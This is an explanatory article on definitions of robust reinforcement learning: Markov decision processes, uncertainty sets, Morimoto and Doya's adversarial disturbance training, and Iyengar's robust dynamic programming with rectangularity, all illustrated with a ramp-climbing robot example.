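# Definitions of robust reinforcement learning

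## What a definition of robustness has to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It receives numerical rewards as it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works when the world differs from the one the program learned in. For example, the floor may be more slippery than in the simulator, a sensor may drift, or an estimate may have been based on too little data.

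The definitions that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) collected from the literature in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* concern robustness to different things: disturbances and modelling errors, unknown probabilities, or varying physical parameters. They nonetheless judged some uses of "robust" fairly consistent. All the definitions they quote start from the same mathematical model of an agent in its surroundings and relax some part of it.

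### The standard model

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes even a robot's motors and sensors, so a worn motor is a change in the environment, just as a wet floor is.

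A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts this loop into mathematical form. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions,
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s,
- rewards r(s, a, s′),
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. For example, if yesterday's rain affects today's grip, the state has to record the rain.

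A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Together with the transition probabilities it fixes how likely every possible future is. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability, at each step, that the process stops and yields no further reward.

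The agent wants the policy with the highest value. Finding it looks hard, because an action taken now changes which situations the agent will face later, and a good reward today may lead into a corner. The Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

The best value attainable from a state, V, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states and maximised over actions. V appears on both sides of this equation, but it can be computed by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side and repeating with each result. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Grand-Clément proves that a policy which takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state, even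 compared with policies that remember the whole past or choose actions at random.

### The ramp robot

A robot has to climb a ramp that is either dry or wet, and it can see which. Going fast earns 10 if the robot reaches the top and 0 if it slides back. Going slow always earns 7.

| Ramp | Chance that fast succeeds | Expected reward, fast | Reward, slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 9 | 7 | Fast |
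| Wet | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Slow |

The task ends after one climb, so the term γ V(s′) in the Bellman equation is zero, and the values are 9 on a dry ramp and 7 on a wet one. The best policy is to go fast when the ramp is dry and slow when it is wet. If the robot had to climb the same dry ramp every day forever, with γ = 0.9, the equation would be V = 9 + 0.9 V, which gives a value of 90. A robot that always goes slow would get 70.

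The probabilities and rewards in the table make up the robot's nominal model. This is the single model, possibly wrong, that the agent trained on or that someone estimated from data.

### Why the best policy on paper can fail

Suppose the engineers measured the 0.9 on new tyres, and the tyres have since worn, so that going fast on a dry ramp now succeeds with probability 0.6. The policy still sends the robot up fast, which earns 6 on average, while going slowly would earn 7. The two speeds earn the same when the probability is 0.7, so below that value the policy makes the wrong choice on every dry day.

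Such errors can come from wear or from estimation, and estimation errors prompted the work on transition probabilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described the current practice as estimating the probabilities from historical data and computing the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact. He warned that this can seriously degrade performance. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) likewise noted that estimates are often far from accurate and that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to them. Simulators have further sources of error. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, mention physical parameters that differ from the simulated ones, sensor errors, noisy or failing actuators, and, for self-driving cars, other drivers who behave in ways not seen in training.

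Small errors can also grow over several steps, because the value of a multi-step task contains products of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément shows this with a two-step example, and longer tasks contain longer products. If the ramp robot earns its reward only after ten successful fast climbs in a row, its chance of earning it is 35 per cent when each climb succeeds with probability 0.9, but 11 per cent when that probability is 0.8. An error of 0.1 in the success probability therefore reduces the value by more than two thirds. Maximisation adds a bias as well, since the action with the highest estimated value is often one whose estimate is too high.

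*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports a computed example in which the optimal policy for the nominal model scored 100 on that model but 31.51 under the most harmful alternative in one set of models. A policy chosen with the whole set in mind raised that worst-case score by about 23 per cent, to 38.69. No policy could guarantee more than that over the set, so most of the drop from 100 was unavoidable.

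### Four questions

"Still works when the world differs" is too loose to compute with. To turn it into mathematics, a definition has to answer four questions:

1. What may differ from the nominal model?
2. By how much?
3. Who picks the difference, when, and knowing what?
4. By what measure is the policy then judged?

**What may differ.** Xu and colleagues use one formula with a single uncertain quantity, which can be the state the agent observes, the action the machine carries out, the reward, or the transition probabilities. Any of the four can be wrong on the ramp. The moisture sensor can read "dry" when the ramp is wet. The motor can run fast when the command is to go slow. The reward at the top can be less than 10, and the tyres can slip more than the table allows. Protecting against one of these errors doesn't protect against the others, because knowing the exact grip, for example, is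 little help to a robot that mistakes a wet ramp for a dry one.

An uncertainty set specifies how much the model can differ from the nominal one. It contains all the alternatives that the policy must withstand, and many papers call it an ambiguity set. Grand-Clément's simplest example contains every transition function whose probabilities are all within some distance ε of the estimated ones, and he suggests adjusting ε for each transition to the number of times it appears in the data. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that authors often centre the set on the nominal model in this way.

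*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that shares its title with Grand-Clément's notes, describes other common shapes. A set can have a separate interval for each probability, be a finite list of complete models, or give each distribution a total budget d. With a budget, the absolute differences from the nominal probabilities may add up to at most d. Any probability one outcome loses must go to others, so a budget of d can move d/2 of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. For the ramp robot, a budget of 0.4 can lower the dry-ramp success rate from 0.9 to 0.7, the break-even point.

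The size of the uncertainty set matters at least as much as its shape. Mathematics alone cannot determine the right size, because someone has to judge which alternatives are plausible. If the set leaves out the real environment, the guarantee does not apply to that environment.

A definition has to specify who picks from the uncertainty set, when, and with what knowledge. Most definitions give the choice to an imagined adversary who picks whatever hurts the policy most. This adversary is often called "nature" in the literature on transition probabilities. In Iyengar's version, the decision maker commits to a policy, and the adversary sees it before picking the probabilities. Definitions also differ on whether the adversary picks once, before the first step, or again at every step.

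The adversary is usually a device for computing a guarantee, since natural disturbances such as weather don't respond to a robot's policy. If a policy earns at least 7 against an opponent who knows it and may pick anything in the set, it earns at least 7 on average under any process that stays within the set and doesn't respond to the policy. The guarantee may be much lower than what the policy would actually earn. In other applications the opponent is real, and Xu and colleagues discuss attackers who tamper with the camera input of a self-driving car. They also point out that many methods meant for natural errors train against an artificial attacker.

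The adversary's knowledge can change the agent's worst-case expected reward even when the uncertainty set stays the same. In an example from a survey by Suilen and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions, a and b, and nature, the adversary, chooses one number between 0.1 and 0.9 that affects both. A high number hurts an agent that chose a, and a low number hurts one that chose b. If nature sees the action first, it chooses 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, and the agent's expected reward is 55 either way. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent's expected reward is 75. Suilen and colleagues note that papers often leave implicit what the adversary knows.

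**By what measure.** The usual choice is the worst-case criterion: judge a policy by its value under the most harmful member of the uncertainty set, and pick the policy for which this value is highest. With 𝒰 for the uncertainty set and V^π,P for the value of policy π under transition probabilities P, the problem is

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒰 of V^π,P(s) ).

An MDP with an uncertainty set in place of its single transition function, judged in this way, is a robust MDP. (Papers often write "sup" and "inf" for "max" and "min", to cover sets in which no single member is the worst.)

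Suppose each success probability for going fast up the ramp can lie anywhere within ε of its nominal value. The worst-case expected reward for going fast on a dry ramp is then 10 × (0.9 − ε). With ε = 0.1 this is 8, which is still more than the 7 for going slow, so the robot should go fast. With ε = 0.3 it is 6, so the robot should go slow. Going slow was already better on the wet ramp, and the adversary can only lower the expected reward for going fast. A robot that guards against errors of up to 0.3 therefore goes slow whether the ramp is wet or dry. If the nominal model is correct, the robot loses 2 points of expected reward on every dry climb. Researchers call this kind of loss conservatism.

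The worst case here is taken over models, not over the random outcomes within a model. If ε is zero, the fast way up a dry ramp still fails one time in ten, but the worst-case criterion still recommends it because its expected return is 9 and the alternative's is 7. Iyengar follows decision analysis in using "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. The wider field has not kept to this usage, and an "uncertainty set" describes ambiguity in his sense.

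The uncertainty set also doesn't require that policies be measured by their worst case. Xu and colleagues also describe a version in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, which tends to give less cautious policies. Suilen and colleagues describe an optimistic reading, in which nature helps the agent. Under that reading, with ε = 0.3, the success rate on the wet ramp can be as high as 0.8, so going fast is worth 8 there and the robot should go fast in all weather. With the same uncertainty set, the worst-case measure makes it go slow in all weather, while the nominal policy does neither.

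### The definitions by date

- **2000:** Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya take into account disturbances acting on the controlled system, along with modelling errors.
- **2005:** Iyengar (2005), the journal version of the 2002 report, addresses ambiguity in the transition probabilities.
- **2022:** Xu and colleagues allow uncertainty in observations, actions, rewards or transitions, under one worst-case formula.
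- **Before 2024:** surveys quoted by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez speak of uncertainty about the model, such as varying physical parameters.
- **2024:** Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez themselves include uncertainty in everything the agent receives.

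## Disturbances acting on the controlled system: Morimoto and Doya

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2000) proposed a kind of reinforcement learning that "explicitly takes into account input disturbance as well as modeling errors". Morimoto and Doya (2005) kept this wording in the journal version, which has the same title.

"Input" here means a signal that enters the controlled system, such as a gust of wind against a pendulum. It doesn't mean what the agent perceives, although machine-learning researchers usually call the data a program receives its input. The 2000 paper assumes that the agent observes the whole state correctly. Ice under the ramp robot's wheels is therefore an input disturbance, but a moisture sensor that reads "dry" on a wet ramp is not.

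### How a modelling error becomes a disturbance

The definition includes both disturbances and modelling errors, but the method handles them in the same way. If the model is wrong, the system ends up somewhere other than the model predicts, just as it would if the model were right and something had pushed the system.

The pendulum that Morimoto and Doya used for their tests makes this concrete. It is a weight on a one-metre rod with a motor at the pivot. For a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, the model is

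θ̈ = 9.8 sin θ − 0.01 θ̇ + T,

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the speed, θ̈ the acceleration and T the motor's torque. Now suppose the real pendulum weighs 3 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.3. Its equation is θ̈ = 9.8 sin θ − 0.1 θ̇ + T/3, and the difference between the two is

w = −(2/3) T − 0.09 θ̇.

So the heavy pendulum moves exactly as the light one would under a disturbance w that cancels two thirds of the motor's torque and adds a little drag.

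This disturbance opposes the motor whenever the motor works, so it does not behave like random noise. Morimoto and Doya note that disturbances due to modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. They therefore turned to H-infinity control, a theory control engineers had developed for uncertain models.

### The H-infinity norm and the small gain theorem

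H-infinity control compares the size of two signals. One is the disturbance w. The other is the error z, which collects whatever should stay small, such as the pendulum's tilt and the effort of the motor. The size of a signal, written ‖z‖, is the square root of its squared value added up over time. The H-infinity norm of the controlled system is the largest possible ratio of error to disturbance:

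‖T_zw‖∞ = sup over w of ‖z‖ / ‖w‖.

T_zw maps the disturbance to the error with the controller in place. If its norm is 2, no disturbance can cause an error more than twice its size.

A modelling error creates a loop. The motor's torque is part of z, the torque produces a disturbance w (as in the pendulum equation above), and w produces more z. By the small gain theorem, if the gain from w to z is at most γ, the system remains stable for any stable mapping from z back to w with a gain below 1/γ. A signal that travels once around the loop is then multiplied by less than 1, so it dies out. With γ = 2, the system remains stable under any modelling error with a gain below 0.5, and a smaller γ allows larger errors.

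(This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor of the standard model, which happens to have the same symbol. Morimoto and Doya discount with a time constant τ instead.)

### A game with a fee

The requirement that the gain be at most γ can be rewritten without a ratio. For a system that starts at rest, it amounts to

∫ ( zᵀz − γ² wᵀw ) dt ≤ 0 for every disturbance w,

where zᵀz is the sum of the squared components of z. Morimoto and Doya treat this as a game. The controller picks its control signal u to make the integral small, and an imagined opponent picks w to make it large:

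V* = min over u of max over w of ∫ ( zᵀz − γ² wᵀw ) dt.

The term γ² wᵀw penalizes the adversary in proportion to the squared size of the disturbance w. It allows disturbances of any size, whereas an uncertainty set puts a hard limit on the adversary.

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation does for this game what the Bellman equation does for an MDP, and breaks it into single moments:

0 = min over u of max over w of [ zᵀz − γ² wᵀw + (∂V*/∂x) f(x, u, w) ].

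Here x is the state and f gives its rate of change, so the last term is the rate at which the future cost changes as the state moves. When both sides act optimally, the current cost equals the rate at which the future cost falls.

Morimoto and Doya remark that no appropriate policy exists if γ is too small. A one-dimensional system shows why. Let the state move according to ẋ = u + w, and let the error count x² + u². If we try V* = P x², the best choices are u = −P x and w = P x / γ², and the equation becomes

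P² (1 − 1/γ²) = 1.

With no adversary (γ infinite), P is 1. It rises to 1.15 at γ = 2 and to 2.4 at γ = 1.1, so the controller pushes back harder as γ falls. At γ = 1 or below, no P solves the equation. Holding x still against a steady push w requires u = −w, which adds a penalty of w² per second. If the adversary's own penalty is less than w² per second, its net gain grows for as long as it keeps pushing, and the worst-case penalty is unbounded whatever the controller does.

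### From control theory to learning

To turn this into reinforcement learning, Morimoto and Doya replaced the error with a reward r and reversed the signs, so that the agent maximises and the adversary minimises. The adversary's fee then becomes a bonus for the agent. The result is the augmented reward

q = r(x, u) + γ² wᵀw,

and the value of a state is the discounted sum of q from then on. The optimal value satisfies

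V*/τ = max over u of min over w of [ r(x, u) + γ² wᵀw + (∂V*/∂x) f(x, u, w) ].

In this formula, the adversary chooses the disturbance after the agent chooses the action. The order does not matter if the action and the disturbance appear in separate terms of both the reward and the dynamics, as they do for the pendulum.

The reward can now be any function, whereas H-infinity control requires a squared error. But under discounting, a finite value no longer implies that the error goes to zero, so the small gain theorem doesn't automatically apply to what the agent learns.

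Their learning method, the actor-disturber-critic, extends an older design called actor-critic, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates values. The new third part, the disturber, chooses disturbances. At each moment:

1. The actor outputs an action and the disturber a disturbance, each with some random noise added for exploration (n_u and n_w).
2. The critic computes δ = q − V/τ + V̇, which is positive if things went better than its estimate implied and negative if they went worse. It uses δ to correct the estimate.
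3. The actor changes its parameters in proportion to +δ n_u, and the disturber changes its own in proportion to −δ n_w. (Each change is also multiplied by a learning rate and by the sensitivity of the output to the parameter.)

If the noise increases the torque and the result is better than expected, the actor will use more torque in that situation next time. The disturber's update has a minus sign, so the disturber gradually learns disturbances that make the result worse. None of these steps requires a model of the dynamics.

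### The fee on the ramp

The ramp robot's task has only one step, so the game can be solved by hand. Let the adversary cut the success probability of going fast on the dry ramp from 0.9 to 0.9 − w, and let it pay γ² w². Going fast is then worth

min over w of [ 10 (0.9 − w) + γ² w² ] = 9 − 25/γ²,

with the worst cut at w = 5/γ². (This holds as long as the cut is no more than 0.9.) Going slow is still worth 7.

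| γ² | Worst cut w | Expected reward, fast | Fee | Score, fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | Fast |
| 20 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 7.75 | Fast |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | Slow |

The robot switches to the slow way when γ² falls below 12.5.

The choice in the middle row differs from the one under the worst-case criterion over an uncertainty set. If the set allows cuts of up to 0.25, the worst case for going fast is 6.5, and the robot should go slow. With a fee of 20 w², the adversary picks the same cut of 0.25, but the fee is added to the robot's payoff, so the robot goes fast.

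The score of 7.75 therefore means that, for any cut w, going fast earns at least 7.75 − 20 w². The robot cannot count on a reward of 7.75 itself. This lower bound falls as the disturbance grows, but it holds for disturbances of any size, whereas a guarantee based on an uncertainty set ends at the edge of the set. Which kind of guarantee is preferable depends on whether anyone can say where the plausible disturbances end.

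On the ramp, even an unpenalized adversary can do only limited damage, because a probability cannot fall below zero. A push on the pendulum has no such limit, so γ can be too small there.

### The pendulum tests

Morimoto and Doya first tested whether the method learns the solution that the theory prescribes. They simplified the pendulum to a linear system near the upright position, set γ to 2.0, and started from a controller that could already balance the pendulum. For linear systems with squared costs, a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives the exact solution. The learned value function converged to this solution, and the actor and the disturber came close to it. The test confirms that the algorithm is correct in a case with a known answer, but it doesn't measure robustness.

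In the second test, the motor had to swing the nonlinear pendulum up and hold it upright. An ordinary learner and a robust one with γ = 0.22 both trained on a pendulum of 1 kg with friction 0.01. Both succeeded, the ordinary learner in fewer swings. On a pendulum of 3 kg with friction 0.3, the robust learner still succeeded, but the ordinary one failed.

The formulas suggest why. The reward includes a penalty of 0.04 for each unit of squared torque, and the penalty for each unit of squared disturbance is 0.22², or about 0.048. Because torque and disturbance act on the pendulum in the same way, the worst disturbance always opposes the motor with 0.04/0.048, or about 83 per cent, of its strength. The agent thus trains as if it were going to lose that share of its torque. The heavier weight takes away 67 per cent.

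One task with one changed setting shows that a controller trained against an adversary can succeed where an ordinary one fails. It doesn't show how far the advantage extends. Because the weight and the friction changed together, it also doesn't show whether the weight or the friction made the ordinary controller fail. The task doesn't test an external disturbance such as a gust, although disturbances come first in the definition.

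It is also unclear whether the adversary was necessary. In the one-dimensional example above, the controller for γ = 2 is identical to an ordinary controller with an effort penalty of 0.75 instead of 1. An ordinary learner with a smaller torque penalty might have lifted the heavy pendulum too, but the 2000 paper doesn't include that comparison.

Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, has more informative results. Morimoto trained controllers with several values of γ on the 1 kg pendulum and looked for the heaviest pendulum each could swing up and hold.

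| γ | Heaviest pendulum (kg) |
|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary learning) | 1.70 |
| 0.60 | 1.76 |
| 0.55 | 1.88 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 2.18 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 |

The steady rise is better evidence than a single success, because it is what the theory predicts as the fee falls.

The thesis also has a less flattering result, from a simulated robot with two joints that had to stand up from the floor. With the friction it had trained on, the robot stood up 27 times in 100 after ordinary training and 17 times after robust training. With six times the friction at the hip, ordinary training gave 11 successes and robust training again 17. The robust controller was indifferent to the change, as intended, but it lost more in the familiar setting than it gained in the new one. (With 100 trials per case, either gap could be due to chance.)

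### Is a modelling error really a disturbance?

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) shows that training with plenty of random noise can fail badly as protection against modelling errors, even if a modelling error is equivalent to a disturbance.

Venkataraman and Seiler used a classic example by the control theorist John Doyle, a small unstable system with noisy measurements. The controller with the best average performance loses control of this system if it responds to commands 0.07 per cent more strongly than in the model, or 2 per cent less strongly. Venkataraman and Seiler then found a policy by trial and error whose cost was 8.3 per cent above the optimum. It was nearly as fragile, tolerating a rise in the response of about 1 per cent or a fall of about 4 per cent.

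In this example, the optimal controller's tolerance shrinks as the random disturbance grows. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that noise enters the feedback loop from outside, whereas model uncertainty is inside it. A random gust doesn't depend on what the controller does, but the missing two thirds of the heavy pendulum's torque do, because they are missing every time the motor pushes.

As a remedy, they multiplied each command during training by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random from between −b and b. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the tolerance increased and ordinary performance declined. A pendulum three times as heavy as expected is a disturbance of the same form, with δ = −2/3.

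This result doesn't refute Morimoto and Doya, because their disturber, unlike a source of noise, responds to the state of the system and so can imitate an error inside the loop. Doyle's example also depends on incomplete observation, and Venkataraman and Seiler note that the corresponding controllers with full knowledge of the state have provably good tolerance. But the result does limit the premise, because a modelling error is a disturbance only in the sense that some disturbance would have the same effect, and that disturbance depends on what the controller does. To protect against the error, the training adversary must be able to respond in the same way and act in the right place. A force at the pivot can reproduce the effect of extra weight or friction, but not that of a faulty angle sensor.

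### Later versions and the overly strong adversary

Morimoto and Atkeson (2002), in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, applied the same idea to a simulated walking robot with five links. Their method improves a planned trajectory step by step, and they included an adversary that could disturb the ankle and the joints but was penalised for doing so. They then tested the controllers with joint friction that the model didn't include. At the higher of two friction levels, a hand-tuned controller fell after 49 steps and the ordinary optimised controller after 24. The robust controller was still walking after 1,000 steps, when they stopped the trial.

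Without disturbances, the robust controller had a slightly higher control cost than the ordinary optimised controller, 3.86 against 3.54. Morimoto and Atkeson also used robustness as a temporary measure. Because the robot no longer kept falling over, they could collect data on the unknown friction and use it to correct the model. A new robust controller based on the corrected model reduced the control cost under high friction from 17.1 to 11.3.

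Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to deep learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They alternately trained two neural networks, a "protagonist" that performs the task and an adversary that applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot. They replaced Morimoto and Doya's penalty on disturbances with a limit on the size of the force, which in effect defines an uncertainty set of forces.

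The adversary learned sensible attacks. For example, when a cart with an upright pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different starting points. For most combinations of changed mass and friction, the policies trained against an adversary earned clearly more reward than those trained without one. On four tasks they also earned more when nothing had changed, so robustness doesn't always reduce ordinary performance. This is possibly because the adversary helped the protagonist to learn at all, since ordinary training on such tasks often ends in a poor policy.

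Learning can also fail because the adversary is too strong. Pinto and colleagues observed that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding. This resembles the problem of too small a γ, but here a solution may well exist that the learner fails to find. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that this happens because knocking over an unstable system is much easier to learn than keeping it up. The adversary learns faster, every attempt ends in failure, and the protagonist sees few situations it could learn from.

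Zhai and colleagues brought back a condition from H-infinity control that limits how much harm a disturbance may do relative to its size. Their method penalises both networks for updates that violate this condition. They tested policies on 100 combinations of masses. On the hopping robot, the success rate was 14.6 per cent without an adversary, 20.4 per cent with Pinto and colleagues' method and 38.4 per cent with the added condition. Adding an adversary can also reduce robustness. Another method in the comparison, in which the adversary alters the agent's chosen action, did worse than training without an adversary on three of four tasks.

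Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, also penalize the adversary for the size of its disturbances. Their cost function contains the term −η² wᵀw, where η has the same role as γ. The algorithm adjusts η during training, so nobody has to guess a value in advance. When the adversary's total payoff is positive, η rises and the penalty increases, and when the total is negative, η falls.

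They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone, which had to follow three paths in random winds of up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 m/s. The method had the lowest average cost in all twelve combinations of path and wind, but its advantage in following the path appeared only in strong wind. In winds of up to 20 m/s, its average distance from the target was 0.21 to 0.22 metres, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for DDPG, a standard method without an adversary. In winds of up to 5 m/s, DDPG was closer, at 0.12 to 0.13 metres, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the method with an adversary.

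The comparison is not quite even because Lee and Lee trained the standard methods only in winds of up to 5 m/s. In their experience, these methods learned nothing useful in stronger winds. The gap at 20 m/s may therefore partly reflect differences in training conditions. Lee and Lee also estimated the ratio of cost to disturbance, which the method is meant to keep low. The method had the lowest ratio in eleven of the twelve cases, but on one path in the strongest wind its ratio was 140, compared with 77 for DDPG. This ratio is only loosely related to the H-infinity norm, since their cost includes a bonus for every step and can be negative.

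Control theorists have extended "robust" to the learning process. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) look for a controller that copes with a mismatch between simulator and reality. They also prove that their algorithm converges to a small neighbourhood of its target if small disturbances affect the learning. This second kind of robustness is a property of the algorithm, and either kind could exist without the other.

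### Whether the term began here

The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" predates Morimoto and Doya, who presented it as the name of a new paradigm. Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) used it in the title of a conference paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, whose proceedings came out in 1994. Morimoto and Doya's 2005 journal article cites that paper, according to the article's reference list on ModelDB, a database of neuroscience models.

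Singh and colleagues used "robust" in a different sense, concerning the damage an agent can do while it is still learning, because trying new actions may drive an expensive robot into a wall. They restricted what the agent could try by giving a simulated robot two ready-made ways of steering, one that heads away from obstacles and one that runs alongside them, and letting it learn only how to mix the two. If the robot can change its motion instantly, every such mixture reaches the goal without a collision. If its acceleration is limited, the guarantee no longer strictly holds, but the risk is still lower.

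In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, this robot learned as much in 100 trials as a robot that directly controlled its acceleration did in more than 20,000. The second robot also hit the walls more than 200 times, though its final solution was 6 per cent better. The paper includes no adversary and no mismatch between a model and the world. A policy could be robust in this sense and still fail if the floor became slippery.

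Reinforcement learning also used adversaries before 2000. Zhai and colleagues credit Morimoto and Doya's 2005 article with introducing the adversarial design into the theory of reinforcement learning, but Morimoto's thesis mentions earlier work of this kind on backgammon, Othello and an aeroplane that evades a missile. In those studies the opponent was another player or a real threat, whereas Morimoto and Doya added an opponent that represents errors in the agent's own model.

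## Ambiguity in transition probabilities: Iyengar's robust dynamic programming

In Iyengar's definition, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities, whereas in Morimoto and Doya's it disturbs the system. Iyengar wanted to make optimal policies less sensitive "to ambiguity in the underlying transition probabilities". He used "ambiguity", as distinct from "uncertainty", to mean that the probabilities themselves are unknown.

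Iyengar's robust dynamic programming is a planning method rather than a learning method. Ordinary dynamic programming uses the Bellman equation to compute a policy from a known model. Iyengar's agent also computes its policy before it acts, but from a given set of models, usually estimated from past records. Iyengar submitted the report in December 2002, two years after Morimoto and Doya's conference paper. The journal article, Iyengar (2005), came out in May 2005, the same year as the journal version of Morimoto and Doya's paper.

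### The definition

Iyengar replaces the single distribution P(· | s, a) in an ordinary MDP with a set of distributions, P(s, a). He calls this kind of robust MDP an ambiguous Markov decision process.

A policy π then comes with a whole collection of probability laws for the future, T^π, one for each way in which the adversary could choose. Its value is the worst case over that collection:

V^π(s) = inf over P in T^π of E_P[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ].

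The optimal value V*(s) is the highest V^π(s) that any policy achieves, including randomized policies and policies that depend on the whole past. Iyengar first treats tasks with a fixed number of steps, leaving out the discount factor and adding a final reward.

The definition so far doesn't restrict how the adversary's choices at different steps fit together. Iyengar adds an assumption that he calls rectangularity, a term he took from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Let d_t be the rule by which the policy picks its action at step t, and let T^{d_t} be the set of transition probabilities open to the adversary at that step. Then T^π is rectangular if

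T^π = T^{d₀} × T^{d₁} × … × T^{d_{N−1}}.

The product means that every combination is possible. Whatever the adversary chose at one step, all its options remain open at the next.

Later papers usually state the assumption for the uncertainty set 𝒰 itself. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, a set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of sets P(s, a), one for each state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, so the probabilities for two actions in the same state may depend on each other.

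*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, explains the difference between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets by whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition distribution. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature in effect sees the action first, because it can choose the worst distribution for each action separately. With an s-rectangular set, nature must choose before seeing the action, so the agent may gain by choosing its action at random.

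### Where the proof needs rectangularity

Let V_n(s) be the best worst-case value from step n onwards. Iyengar's proof that a version of the Bellman equation still holds has four steps:

1. Split the adversary's choice into p, the probabilities for the coming step, and P̄, those for all later steps. The coming reward depends on p alone.
2. Move the choice of P̄ inside the expectation over the coming step:
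min over (p, P̄) of E_p[ r + E_P̄[later rewards] ] = min over p of E_p[ r + min over P̄ of E_P̄[later rewards] ].
3. Replace the later worst-case value with the best attainable one, V_{n+1}. The agent can't exceed it, and gets as close to it as it likes by following a nearly optimal policy from the next step on.
4. Drop random choices. A random choice between actions is worth an average of their worst-case values, which is never more than the highest of them.

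What remains is the robust Bellman equation:

V_n(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V_{n+1}(s′) ] ).

Step 2 uses rectangularity. The adversary picks p and P̄ as a pair on the left-hand side, but on the right-hand side it picks the worst P̄ for each possible next state, regardless of p. If some P̄ cannot follow some p, the right-hand side can be lower than the left-hand side.

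For example, suppose the ramp robot has to cross an icy ramp and then a muddy one, and earns a reward of 10 only if it crosses both. An unknown number u between 0 and 0.3 describes its tyre tread. The robot crosses the ice with probability 0.9 − u and the mud with probability 0.6 + u, so a tread that is worse on ice is better on mud. The probability of crossing both is (0.9 − u)(0.6 + u), which is at least 0.54 for every possible tread, so the expected reward is at least 5.4.

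The robust Bellman equation works backwards. The worst success probability on the mud is 0.6, so reaching the mud is worth 6. The worst on the ice is also 0.6, so setting out is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. This calculation uses a tread of 0 on the mud and 0.3 on the ice, but no tyre has both. If a detour earns 5 for certain, the robot takes it, although crossing with any real tyre would earn at least 5.4 on average.

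Under rectangularity, the set includes the impossible tyre, so 3.6 is the correct worst case. The assumption makes the equation valid by giving the adversary more freedom, but it also makes the result conservative wherever the probabilities share a cause. *Robust Markov Decision Process* gives the example of a patient's genes, which affect the course of a disease in every state of health. Iyengar warned that rectangularity is not always appropriate, especially when the true probabilities never change.

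According to *Robust Markov Decision Process*, however, finding the best policy is NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, which need not be rectangular. This means no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard for such a set.

Iyengar wrote that the robust Bellman equation gives the right values "if and only if" rectangularity holds. His theorem proves the "if". A weaker form of the "only if" came much later. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works in all generality. Grand-Clément explains that this means the method has to work for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. For particular rewards, it may work with other sets too. In the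 example of the two ramps, if the robot earned 10 for the icy ramp alone, the value of setting out would be 6 whether or not the same tread applied to both ramps.

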